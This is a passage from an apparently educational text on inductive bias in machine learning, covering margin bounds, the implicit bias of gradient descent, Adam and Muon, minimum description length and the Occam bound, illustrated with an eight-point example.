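The Gaussian kernel is k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the ordinary distance between two points in some chosen unit. It places every point at distance 1 from the origin of the new space, and two points at distance √(2 − 2k) from each other. Points 1 unit apart end up 0.89 apart, but points 3 units apart and points 50 units apart both end up about 1.41 apart. A wide gap in this space therefore requires separation between nearby points of different classes, and long distances add almost nothing. At R every kernel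 value is below e⁻¹²⁰⁰, so the score is almost exactly the intercept. The linear classifier gives R a score of 8, four times that of any training point, although no training point is near it.

### When a wide gap guarantees a low error

The usual argument for a wide gap is a bound on the error rate for new examples. Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved the first one in 1999, and Larsen and Schalburg's is the latest in the series. Suppose that all the data lie within some radius of the origin, and let g be the margin divided by that radius. If a boundary through the origin separates n i.i.d. training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples is at most

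c × [ ln(e·g²n) / (g²n) + ln(e/δ) / n ],

where e is 2.718…, c is a constant and g must be at least 1/√n. The theorem leaves c unspecified, so the table assumes c = 1, with δ = 0.05.

| Case | g | n | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| many examples | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.8% |
| the eight points, with the origin moved to (1.5, 0.5) | 0.447 | 8 | 142% |
| 300 points with the same g | 0.447 | 300 | 9.8% |
| n perpendicular points, all at distance 1 | 1/√n | any | over 100% |

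The bound in the first case is informative, and would still be if c were 10, which would make it 8%. The bound for the eight points is vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Dividing the second feature by ten reduces g to 0.335, which is too small for the theorem to apply to eight examples.

The perpendicular points show why some data sets must get a vacuous bound. With at least as many features as examples, each of the n examples can lie along its own axis. A boundary through the origin can then separate them under any labelling, even a random one, and the largest margin is always exactly 1/√n. Separating the data is therefore not evidence of a real pattern in this case, and the small margin reflects that.

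The bound does not depend on the number of features, because a boundary with a wide gap tolerates small changes. This makes the bound useful for kernels, whose feature spaces can have infinitely many dimensions. The rates for k-NN, by contrast, worsen quickly with dimension. The proof projects the data at random into a space with far fewer dimensions (the number grows roughly as 1/g²) and then rounds w to a point on a grid. Most training points stay on the correct side. Rounding leaves a finite set of candidate boundaries, so a counting bound like the one for a finite hypothesis class applies.

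Larsen and Schalburg also cover the soft margin. If 1% of the training points in the first row of the table had a margin below 0.1, the bound would rise from 0.8% to about 2.5%. Their improvement on earlier bounds is modest. With every constant set to 1, the 1999 version gives about 13% for the first row, and a 2020 version gives about 1.2%. But the new formula matches a known lower bound up to constants, which means that for some data sources a boundary with the given margin has an error rate of this order. Nobody can therefore prove a much better general guarantee from the margin and the sample size alone.

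For a fixed data set, the maximum-margin boundary has the lowest error bound of all the boundaries that separate the classes. This is a weak reason to prefer it, because a boundary with a higher bound may still make fewer errors. The comparison also assumes a fixed choice of units and kernel, which determined all three predictions in the example.

### Gradient descent and the widest gap

An SVM finds the widest gap because its designers made that the training objective. Most current models, including neural networks, learn by gradient descent, which starts from some set of weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. The usual loss for classification is the logistic loss, which has no explicit term for the margin. Each training point contributes log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the point's score multiplied by its label.

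Even so, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on this loss ends up with the SVM's boundary. If the data are separable, the step size small enough and t the number of steps, then from any starting point

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. (In the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t.) The weights grow for ever, but their direction converges to that of ŵ, and only the direction affects the predictions.

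The proof starts from the fact that no finite w minimises the loss. Once w separates the data, making it longer raises every s and lowers the loss further, so w grows without limit. Each training point's weight in the gradient is roughly proportional to e⁻ˢ, so as w grows, the points with the smallest s dominate. For the eight points with w = (10, 10) and b = −20, the support vectors have s = 10 and the other four points have s = 20, so each support vector has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of each of the others. Later steps therefore add almost nothing to w except multiples of the support vectors. In the limit, w is a sum of support vectors with the correct signs, which is the condition that identifies the hard-margin solution.

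The direction converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is proportional only to 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, which makes the loss a thousand times smaller. This is a reason to continue training after the training error reaches zero.

Soudry and colleagues illustrate the point with a convolutional network trained to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the error on validation images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on the validation images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts this rise, since growing weights increase the loss on every image that the model still gets wrong. Soudry and colleagues conclude that people should use the validation error, not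 the validation loss, to decide when to stop training. However, the accuracy gain is tiny and comes from a single run. The theorem covers linear classifiers and some special cases in which only one layer of a network is learning.

It also covers only boundaries through the origin. The standard way to allow other boundaries is to add a feature that always equals 1 and treat its weight as the intercept b, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². For the eight points in their original units, the boundary is still x₁ + x₂ = 2. With the second feature divided by ten, it is about x₁ + 0.025x₂ = 1.513, which gives P, Q and R the same labels as the SVM's boundary.

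### Adam, sign descent and Muon

Few people train large networks with plain gradient descent. Many use Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradients are steady, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the same amount per step. Sign descent makes the amounts exactly equal by using only the sign of each gradient. Muon, introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices of weights and makes all the singular values of the update equal, so that the update stretches no direction more than any other.

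Each of these optimisers has its own measure of the size of w, and on separable data it tends to maximise the smallest s divided by that size. The measure is the Euclidean length for gradient descent and the max-norm, the largest absolute value of any weight, for sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that Adam also maximises the max-norm margin when there are two classes. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended the result to any number of classes. They also showed that spectral descent, which is Muon without its running average, maximises the margin for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The difference from the maximum margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√t for sign descent and 1/t^(1/3) for Adam, both much faster than the 1/log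 t of gradient descent.

In their original units, the eight points have the same best boundary, x₁ + x₂ = 2, under the Euclidean norm and the max-norm. The two norms give different boundaries once we divide the second feature by ten. The points (1, 0) and (2, 1) again require w₁ + 0.1w₂ ≥ 2. Minimizing the max-norm means making the larger weight as small as possible. Both weights must then be equal, because raising the smaller one to match the larger helps meet the constraint without increasing the max-norm. In the original units, the boundary is x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 1.55 for the max-norm and x₁ + 0.01x₂ = 1.505 for the Euclidean norm.

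The two coefficients follow from how each optimiser updates the weights. Dividing a feature by ten cuts its weight's effect on the score to a tenth. Under gradient descent, the weight's gradient also shrinks to a tenth, so the feature's influence falls by a factor of 100. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign, so the influence falls by just a factor of ten.

The two boundaries agree on P, Q and R but disagree on the point (0.5, 20). For the Euclidean boundary, the point's score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, below the threshold of 1.505, so the label is "negative". For the max-norm boundary, the score is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, above the threshold of 1.55, so the label is "positive". The boundaries also disagree in a thin wedge among the training points, which contains (1.45, 1.5), for example. So two people could use the same data, hypothesis class and loss, reach zero training error, and still get different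 predictions because they chose different optimisers.

Soudry and colleagues had already seen this on a small data set whose second feature they had multiplied by 20. After two million passes, Adam had not reached the Euclidean maximum-margin boundary. The experiments in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* are consistent with this, but they used whichever of ten random data sets had the largest difference between the two boundaries.

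### What changes the outcome for Adam

The max-norm result applies to an idealised version of Adam that has no stability constant, uses all the training data at every step and lowers its learning rate (step size) over time. Changing any of these can change which margin Adam maximises.

Adam adds a small stability constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸ in the PyTorch library, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. As training continues, the gradients become much smaller than ε. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number, which amounts to gradient descent, and in the limit it maximises the Euclidean margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long this takes in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. For a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, the steps start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)². The classifier approaches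 the Euclidean solution only after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, because w is already long when the steps start to resemble gradient descent, and later steps barely turn it. For ε = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε)² is about 340, while 1/ε is 100 million.

Their experiments support this. On synthetic data with ε = 10⁻¹¹, more than 83% of the difference in Euclidean margin remained when the steps already resembled gradient descent. They also trained small networks to tell handwritten 3s from 6s, which typically took fewer than ten steps. After 100,000 steps, none of the eight runs with ε = 10⁻⁸ had moved even halfway from sign descent's margin to gradient descent's. For realistic amounts of training, the max-norm is usually the better description, and the Euclidean limit matters mainly in theory.

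Batching is harder to dismiss, because nearly everyone trains on small batches instead of the full data set. Suppose two training examples both pull one weight by +1, but pull another by +3 and −2. The average pulls are 1 and 0.5. With the full data set at every step, Adam divides each average by its own size, so both weights move at full speed. If Adam instead sees one example at a time and averages over many steps, it divides each average by the root mean square of the separate pulls, which is 1 for the first weight and 2.55 for the second. The second weight moves only a fifth as fast as the first, because the examples pull it in opposite directions.

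Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, proved that using one example per step can change the solution Adam converges to. In their constructed data sets, all the features of an example have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). On these, Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum margin, while full-batch Adam converges to the max-norm one. On random Gaussian data, per-sample Adam reached neither solution but ended up closer to the Euclidean one. For general data, the limit depends on the data set. Signum, which is sign descent with a running average, keeps its max-norm bias at every batch size if the average goes back far enough.

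The learning rate matters most in deep networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the linear results to networks in which multiplying every weight by a factor a multiplies the output by aᴸ. For a plain network without intercepts, L is the number of layers. Adam and Signum still favour the max-norm margin, and Muon favours the margin measured by the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), which for three layers is t^(−2/3). It shows only that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, so the margin may not be the widest possible.

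*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), by the same two researchers, examines learning rates that decay more slowly. For a learning rate proportional to t^α, the max-norm result holds up to α = 1/L − 1/2 if the gradients also converge in direction and none of their components vanishes. This range includes the common 1/√t schedule for any network with two or more layers. Above this limit the result fails, and there is no single margin that Adam maximises in every run, even for deep linear networks. A constant learning rate is above the limit for networks with more than two layers.

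In this regime the squared gradients shrink about as fast as Adam's running average discounts old values, so the relative step sizes of the weights settle at values that depend on the course of training. Adam still tends to maximise a weighted Euclidean margin, but the weighting differs from run to run, and different starting weights can lead to different boundaries on the same data. For a deep network trained at a constant learning rate, knowing the optimiser is therefore not enough to identify the bias.

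### Measured effects on test error

None of these theorems shows that one norm gives better predictions than another. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, measured the difference for classifiers with many classes. They compared row normalisation, which rescales each class's part of the gradient to the same Euclidean length, with Adam and Muon. The margin for row normalisation uses the length of the longest class weight vector.

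Kim and colleagues generated synthetic data by giving each class a random centre and adding noise around it. On such data, row normalisation makes each class's weight vector point towards the class's centre. Full-batch Adam tends to make it point towards the vector of the centre's signs instead, which in high dimensions is about 37 degrees away. In six versions with 60 classes, 20 features and noise stretched in random directions, row normalisation was on average between 2.8 and 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the other methods. The exact gaps are a little uncertain because Kim and colleagues chose each method's learning rate on the same examples they used to score it, but row normalisation was the most accurate on all 30 data sets in every version.

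The effect on a real language model was much smaller. The test used a trained model with 58 million parameters, whose last layer was erased and then retrained with each optimiser while the other layers stayed fixed. The results were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. Row normalisation reached 28.65, Muon 28.70 and Adam 28.72. The order was the same in all five runs, but the best and worst scores differed by only about a quarter of a per cent. With half as much training, in a single run, row normalisation was only 0.015% better than Adam.

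Kim and colleagues also reversed the order by building data in which the features that best distinguish the classes are also the noisiest. Adam won on all 30 data sets, because its tendency to make weights equal in size kept it from relying too heavily on those features. They then applied a random rotation to the same kind of data, so that the noisy directions no longer lined up with individual features, and row normalisation won on all 30. Rotation doesn't change the Euclidean distances between points, so Adam's advantage depended on which directions served as features.

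## Minimum description length: prefer the shortest account of the data

The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the hypothesis that lets us write down the training data in the fewest bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the idea with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random, and a code that exploits the imbalance needs about 7,200 bits. Any regularity in the data allows a shorter description, so looking for short descriptions means looking for regularities.

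### Code lengths and probabilities

A code assigns each possible message a string of bits, its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code. Half of all long bit strings begin with 0, a quarter with 10 and a quarter with 11, which leaves no room for a fourth codeword. In general, a codeword of l bits takes up a share 2^(−l) of all long strings, and the shares can't add up to more than 1, a limit called the Kraft inequality.

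These shares behave like probabilities, and any probability distribution also has a corresponding code that uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, apart from rounding. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, encoding the label takes 0.15 bits when it is positive and 3.32 bits when it is negative, so better predictions make a shorter code. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), is the same code length computed with the natural logarithm, for a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

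### The two-part code on the eight points

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. His original version has two parts and chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D given H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data once the receiver has it. A more complicated hypothesis can shorten the second part, but it lengthens the first.

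For the eight points, suppose that the receiver already has the coordinates and lacks only the labels. The sender can use three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Codeword | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| cut on one feature | 0, then the feature (1 bit), which side is positive (1 bit) and the gap between neighbouring values (2 bits) | 5 |
| line in both features | 10, then three 4-bit whole numbers a, b and c; a point is positive if ax₁ + bx₂ > c | 14 |
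| list of the labels | 11, then the eight labels | 10 |

Each kind can reproduce all eight labels, so L(D given H) is zero and only L(H) matters. The shortest rule is the cut x₁ = 1.5, at 5 bits. It labels P negative, Q positive and R negative. The list would not label any of them, like a learner without a bias.

The code specifies only that the cut lies between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, and a convention places it halfway. P has x₁ = 1.4, so its label depends on that convention. Q and R are well outside the gap.

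Dividing the second feature by ten changed predictions for both 1-NN and the maximum-margin classifier. It has no effect here, because the values of each feature keep their order and the same cut still costs 5 bits. But this code is sensitive to something that the other two methods ignore. Suppose that we describe each point by u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. This turns the plane by 45 degrees, with a reflection, and multiplies every distance by √2. Neither 1-NN nor the maximum-margin classifier changes any prediction. The shortest rule under the code, however, is now a different one:

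| Features | Shortest rule | Bits | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ = 1.5 | 5 | negative | positive | negative |
| u and v | u = 2 | 5 | positive | negative | positive |

The rule u = 2 is the maximum-margin line x₁ + x₂ = 2, which takes 14 bits to encode in the original features. The old cut becomes u + v = 3, which takes 14 bits in the new features. So two people using the same code on the same objects get opposite predictions for all three points if one records two lengths and the other records their sum and difference.

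Grünwald warns that the two-part method is "in danger of becoming arbitrary" because a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it, offers a partial remedy. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes that length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. With enough data the constant hardly matters, but with eight labels it can easily exceed the length of the whole message.

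### When a rule makes mistakes

A rule that gets some labels wrong can still be part of a short description if the sender adds a list of exceptions. With n examples and k exceptions, stating k takes log₂(n + 1) bits and identifying the exceptions takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. For the eight points, stating that there are no exceptions adds 3.2 bits each to the cut and the line. The cut is still the shortest description, at 8.2 bits.

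Suppose that twelve more points arrive, that x₁ + x₂ = 2 classifies all twenty correctly, and that two bits still identify the gap. The line then takes 18.4 bits. If the cut x₁ = 1.5 gets two of the twenty wrong, it takes 17.0 bits and remains the choice, but with three errors it takes 19.5 bits and the line replaces it. The code gives cuts a fixed 9-bit advantage, but the number of bits needed to encode errors grows with the data, so this is a preference bias that evidence can overrule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trade-off to predict which cues a neural network will learn from a given amount of data.

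### The connection with Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Since a codeword of l bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−l), the code above amounts to a prior of 1/32 for each cut and 1/16,384 for each line. Minimising L(H) + L(D given H) therefore picks the hypothesis with the highest product of prior and data probability.

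A full Bayesian analysis averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by that product, instead of picking one. If a, b and c run from −8 to 7, then 120 of the 4,096 lines get all eight training labels right. Their combined weight is 120/16,384, and the cut's weight is 512/16,384. The cut therefore has about 81% of the weight among the rules that make predictions, so the average agrees with it on P, Q and R.

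Bayesian inference and MDL can use the same arithmetic but interpret the weights differently. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, explain that a large Bayesian prior expresses a belief that a hypothesis is true, or at least that acting as if it were true will give the best predictions. In MDL, users may give a simple hypothesis a short codeword only because they hope it will predict reasonably well from little data, while expecting a more complicated one to do better eventually.

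### Normalised maximum likelihood

The two-part code wastes bits. All 120 lines give the same eight labels, so a receiver who only wants the labels doesn't need to know which line the sender chose. Rissanen later moved to one-part codes, which use a whole hypothesis class to encode the data without specifying any one hypothesis.

The most basic of these is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code, which Shtarkov published in 1987. For every data set that could have occurred, find the hypothesis in the class that fits it best and note the probability that this hypothesis gives to it. These probabilities add up to more than 1, because each data set gets its own favourite hypothesis. Dividing by their sum turns them into a proper distribution:

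p_NML(D) = p(D given the best H for D) / Σ p(D′ given the best H for D′),

where the sum runs over every possible data set D′. The logarithm of the sum is the complexity of the class. Adding hypotheses to a class can improve the fit, but it also raises this charge.

For rules that fix every label, the sum equals the number of labellings that the class can produce. The cuts in the table can produce 12 of the 256 possible labellings of the eight points, and straight lines can produce 54.

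| Class | Two-part code | NML code, with the same prefix |
|---|---|---|
| cuts | 5 bits | 1 + log₂ 12 = 4.6 bits |
| lines | 14 bits | 2 + log₂ 54 = 7.8 bits |
| lists | 10 bits | 2 + log₂ 256 = 10 bits |

The line was longer than the list under the two-part code only because three 4-bit numbers use more bits than needed to identify one of 54 labellings. NML removes that excess, but its result still depends on the features. With u and v, cuts can produce 14 labellings and take 4.8 bits, while lines still take 7.8, so the choice is again the rule u = 2. Someone still has to decide to treat cuts on the recorded features as a separate class.

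NML guards against overfitting noisy data. For example, suppose we toss a coin eight times and compare two classes, one containing only the fair coin and the other containing coins of every possible bias. The sum for the second class is 4.245, so its complexity is 2.09 bits.

| Code | 6 heads, 2 tails | 7 heads, 1 tail |
|---|---|---|
| fair coin | 8.00 bits | 8.00 bits |
| best bias, chosen after seeing the tosses | 6.49 bits | 4.35 bits |
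| NML code for all biases | 8.58 bits | 6.43 bits |
| prequential code for all biases | 8.37 bits | 6.26 bits |

The best-fitting bias always matches the data at least as well as the fair coin, so fit alone could never favour the fair coin. With the complexity penalty included, the fair coin still gives the shorter description for six heads, but not for seven.

The regret is the number of extra bits a code needs compared with the best hypothesis in hindsight. NML has the same regret for every data set, here 2.09 bits, and no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. It also treats all the hypotheses in a class alike, so the user doesn't have to invent codewords for them. However, Grünwald and Roos point out that its normalizing sum is infinite for most common classes with unbounded outcomes, including normal distributions with an unknown mean. The user must then add a weighting over hypotheses,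 which they call a luckiness function, and this brings back some of the arbitrary choice that NML had removed.

### Prequential coding

The last row of the table comes from a prequential ("predictive sequential") code, an idea that Philip Dawid and Rissanen both published in 1984.

1. Predict the first example with some default probabilities, and pay −log₂ p bits for what actually happens.
2. Fit the learner to that example, predict the second one, and pay for it in the same way.
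3. Continue to the end, always predicting from earlier examples only, and add up the costs.

The receiver can repeat each fit from the examples decoded so far, so the sender never transmits a hypothesis. For the coin, one good choice is to predict heads with probability (h + ½)/(m + 1) after h heads in m tosses. This gives ½ at the start, ¾ after one head and 5/6 after two. The plain frequency h/m would fail because it gives tails a probability of zero after a single head, and encoding a tail would then take infinitely many bits.

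Both prequential totals in the table are slightly below the NML ones. When all eight tosses are heads, the prequential code has a regret of 2.35 bits and its total is higher than the NML one.

Prequential coding can use predictions from any method that gives probabilities, so it is practical even for learners whose NML sum is infeasible to compute. One chooses a learner instead of a code for hypotheses. Grünwald and Roos compare the procedure to cross-validation, except that it tests the learner only on examples that come later in the sequence than those it was trained on.

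### BIC and what a short code guarantees

For a well-behaved class with k adjustable numbers (parameters), all the codes described so far have roughly the same length if we design them sensibly:

−log₂ p(D given the best H) + (k/2) log₂ n + a constant.

Leaving out the constant gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing statistical models. Each parameter adds about 5 bits with a thousand examples and 10 bits with a million, because n examples determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n and finer digits aren't worth stating. With little data, the missing constant can change the outcome. For six heads in eight tosses, BIC adds 1.5 bits for the unknown bias. The total is 7.99 bits, just under the 8 bits for a fair coin, so BIC selects the biased coin, while NML and the prequential code both select the fair one.

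The formula also gives a guarantee about prediction. Over 1,000 tosses, the prequential code for the coin is less than 6 bits longer than the code based on the best fixed bias, chosen in hindsight. This bound, under 0.006 bits per toss, holds for every sequence of heads and tails, with no i.i.d. assumption. But as with empirical risk minimisation, the comparison is only with other hypotheses in the class, and no fixed bias predicts a strict alternation of heads and tails well. The guarantee also covers only the total over examples the learner has already seen, not the next one.

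Any claim about new examples needs assumptions about their source. If the data are i.i.d. and one of finitely many well-behaved classes contains the true distribution, MDL eventually chooses the smallest class that does, with probability one. Grünwald and Roos also describe how MDL can fail when every class is wrong. In 2007 Grünwald and John Langford constructed an infinite list of classes in which one predicts better than the rest, but MDL can go on choosing a worse one however much data it receives. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later found the same problem in ordinary linear regression. With a finite list, MDL eventually recovers, but before that it may make very bad choices even at fairly large sample sizes. Their remedy for the Bayesian version is to raise the probability of the data to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior.

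None of these results shows that a short hypothesis is more likely to be true than a long one, which is a separate question about Occam's razor.

### How many bits a neural network needs

Neural networks seem poorly suited to MDL because they often have far more weights than training examples. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how many bits it takes to send the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to someone who already has the images. The table gives the results in thousands of bits.

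| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| no learning, all ten labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| two-part, with 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The two-part code fails because sending the weights takes far more bits than sending the labels directly. The variational code saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary, and training minimises the total length. The prequential code was still far shorter, although its networks were trained in the ordinary way. The networks with the shortest prequential codes also classified 99.5% of MNIST test images and 93.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A network with many weights can therefore give a short description of the labels, provided that the description doesn't have to include the weights.

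Description length also distinguishes learning from memorising. A large network can reach zero training error on random labels as well as on real ones. But a counting argument shows that random labels are very unlikely to have a short description. Any code that the sender and receiver fix before seeing the labels has less than a 0.1% chance of saving more than 11 bits on them.

Prequential codes work less well for large networks, which predict badly at first. One network needed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images before the total number of bits it used fell below the number needed to send the labels without learning, although its predictions were good enough to save bits after about 1,000. A comparison based on the total can therefore favour a small network when a large one already predicts better. Switching between networks partway through the data reduces the problem.

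Blier and Ollivier suggested measuring the information in a network's weights by the prequential code length of the labels minus their code length under the final network. This difference is again a regret. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the suggestion precise. They consider the same images with many possible sets of labels, and the weights that training would produce for each set. The best code for the weights gives short codewords to those that come up often. The average regret is at least the average length of this code, under a condition that roughly requires the network to fit its labels well without its weights uniquely identifying those labels. There is no direct way to check this condition for a real network.

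They then trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths and training settings. The regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, which is the difference between test error and training error. A direct estimate of the information in the weights, from earlier work on the same settings, had a correlation of only 0.08. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the regret and the gap were also closely related across 99 networks. Three networks that had barely learned their training data had negative regrets, which can't be a bound on any length.

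These correlations are less surprising than they look, because prequential coding scores each block of examples before the network trains on it, so the code length is a sum of errors on new examples. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this point about its own use of the method, which estimates a network's description length from its loss during training, and calls the estimate "not rigorous". Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on test error, but it is too weak to be useful in practice. It includes a term for stating which examples were in the training set, and by their formula this term alone makes the bound loose enough to allow an error on every test example.

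*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a related measure. As Yang and colleagues describe it, this measure subtracts the final network's loss on test examples instead of training examples. Computing it requires more than the training data, but memorising training labels doesn't lower the amount subtracted.

### Training networks to have short descriptions

Description length changes a network's bias only if it is part of the training objective, so measuring it after training has no effect on the bias. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) included it in the objective in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They trained small recurrent networks to read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. The strings came from six formal languages, such as well-matched brackets, simple sums and a fragment of English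 about dogs chasing dogs.

The objective was L(H) + L(D given H), with L(H) covering the network's units, connections and weights. Each weight was a fraction, and longer fractions added more to L(H). A weight of 1/10 therefore adds less than 1,117/50,000, although the second number is smaller. The usual penalties depend only on size, adding up either the absolute values of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2), so a network can still store a lot of information in the later digits of small weights.

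This objective has no gradient, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. They scored each final network by how far its average loss on test strings exceeded the lowest possible loss, which they could calculate because they had written the grammars. The largest excess across the six languages was 2.0% with MDL, 16.1% with L1, 21.3% with L2 and 39.4% with no penalty except a cap on network size.

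The comparison shows which networks score best under each objective, but not whether a search using MDL would find a good one from scratch, because every starting population included a network that already solved the task. The MDL searches didn't always keep that solution. On strings with two kinds of bracket, a search that could change only the weights found an exact network of 490 bits. A search that could also change the architecture ended with an inexact network of 327 bits, which scored better under MDL because it needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. If that 9-bit gap grew in proportion to the data, the 490-bit network would score better only with about 19 times as many training strings.

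Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, wanted an objective that works with gradient descent and with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They proved that some description-length objectives for transformers are close to the ideal of the shortest program. As the allowed network size grows, the minimum of such an objective comes within a constant of the best any two-part code could achieve. In the version they tested, groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves, so weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few values. The choice of prior still sets the inductive bias for any network of finite size.

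The test was parity: deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Every network in the table got all its training strings right, and the last column gives its accuracy on strings of lengths that were not in its training data.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy at new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | standard | not measured | 56.4% |
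| random | description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| built by hand | description length | 870 | 100% |

The hand-built network's description is over 3,000 times shorter than the trained network's, and only the hand-built network handles new lengths reliably. The objective therefore strongly favours the right solution on this task, but gradient descent from random weights doesn't reach it. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. During training, the bell curves in the prior merged into a single broad one. The hand-built solution kept several narrow ones, which made the description of its weights much shorter.

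## Occam's razor: what a preference for simplicity guarantees

In the parity test, the network with by far the shorter description was also the one that handled strings of new lengths. Someone following Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that both fit the facts, would have chosen that network. The advice goes back to the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, who was concerned with how many kinds of thing to suppose exist. In machine learning it has become a rule for choosing hypotheses, and people defend it with two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, or at least to predict well, and whether this holds depends on the world. The second is a theorem, which states that a learner with few hypotheses to choose from is unlikely to find one that fits its data by luck.

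### The Occam bound

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with its data is also a successful learning algorithm. The core of the argument is a bound. If a rule takes b bits to state and fits m i.i.d. training examples exactly, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on new examples is at most

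(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof is short:

1. A rule with an error rate above ε gets any one training example right with a probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. For each rule, set ε equal to the bound above. Then e^(−εm) is exactly δ × 2^(−b).
3. By the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^(−b) for all the codewords in a prefix code add up to at most 1. So the chance that any rule at all fits the data while its error rate exceeds its own bound is at most δ.

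With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit rule that fits has an error rate of at most 7.2%. For a 1,000-bit rule the bound is 70%, which is useless for yes-or-no labels. A list of 1,000 such labels also takes 1,000 bits, so a rule of that length could simply be a stored copy of them. The bound is informative only when b is well below m.

The eight points are too few to give even the shortest rule a useful guarantee. The cut x₁ = 1.5 takes 5 bits, and the bound on its error rate is 81%. If it fit 65 points in all, the bound would fall to 10%. The 14-bit line would need to fit 127 points for the same bound.

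### Short codewords for complicated rules

The proof does not depend on what the rules are like. Suppose the instances are strings of twenty binary digits, of which there are about a million, and we label each one by tossing a coin. The resulting rule almost certainly takes about a million bits to state in any ordinary programming language. We then make 1,024 such rules and give each a 10-bit number before seeing any data. If one of them fits 1,000 training examples, its error rate is at most 1.0% with 95% confidence, because b is now 10.

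Real data will almost certainly not fit any of those 1,024 rules. The bound applies only if a rule with a short codeword does fit, and then it applies equally to random rules and simple ones. The user has to fix the code before seeing the data, since otherwise anyone could give the shortest codeword to whichever rule happened to fit.

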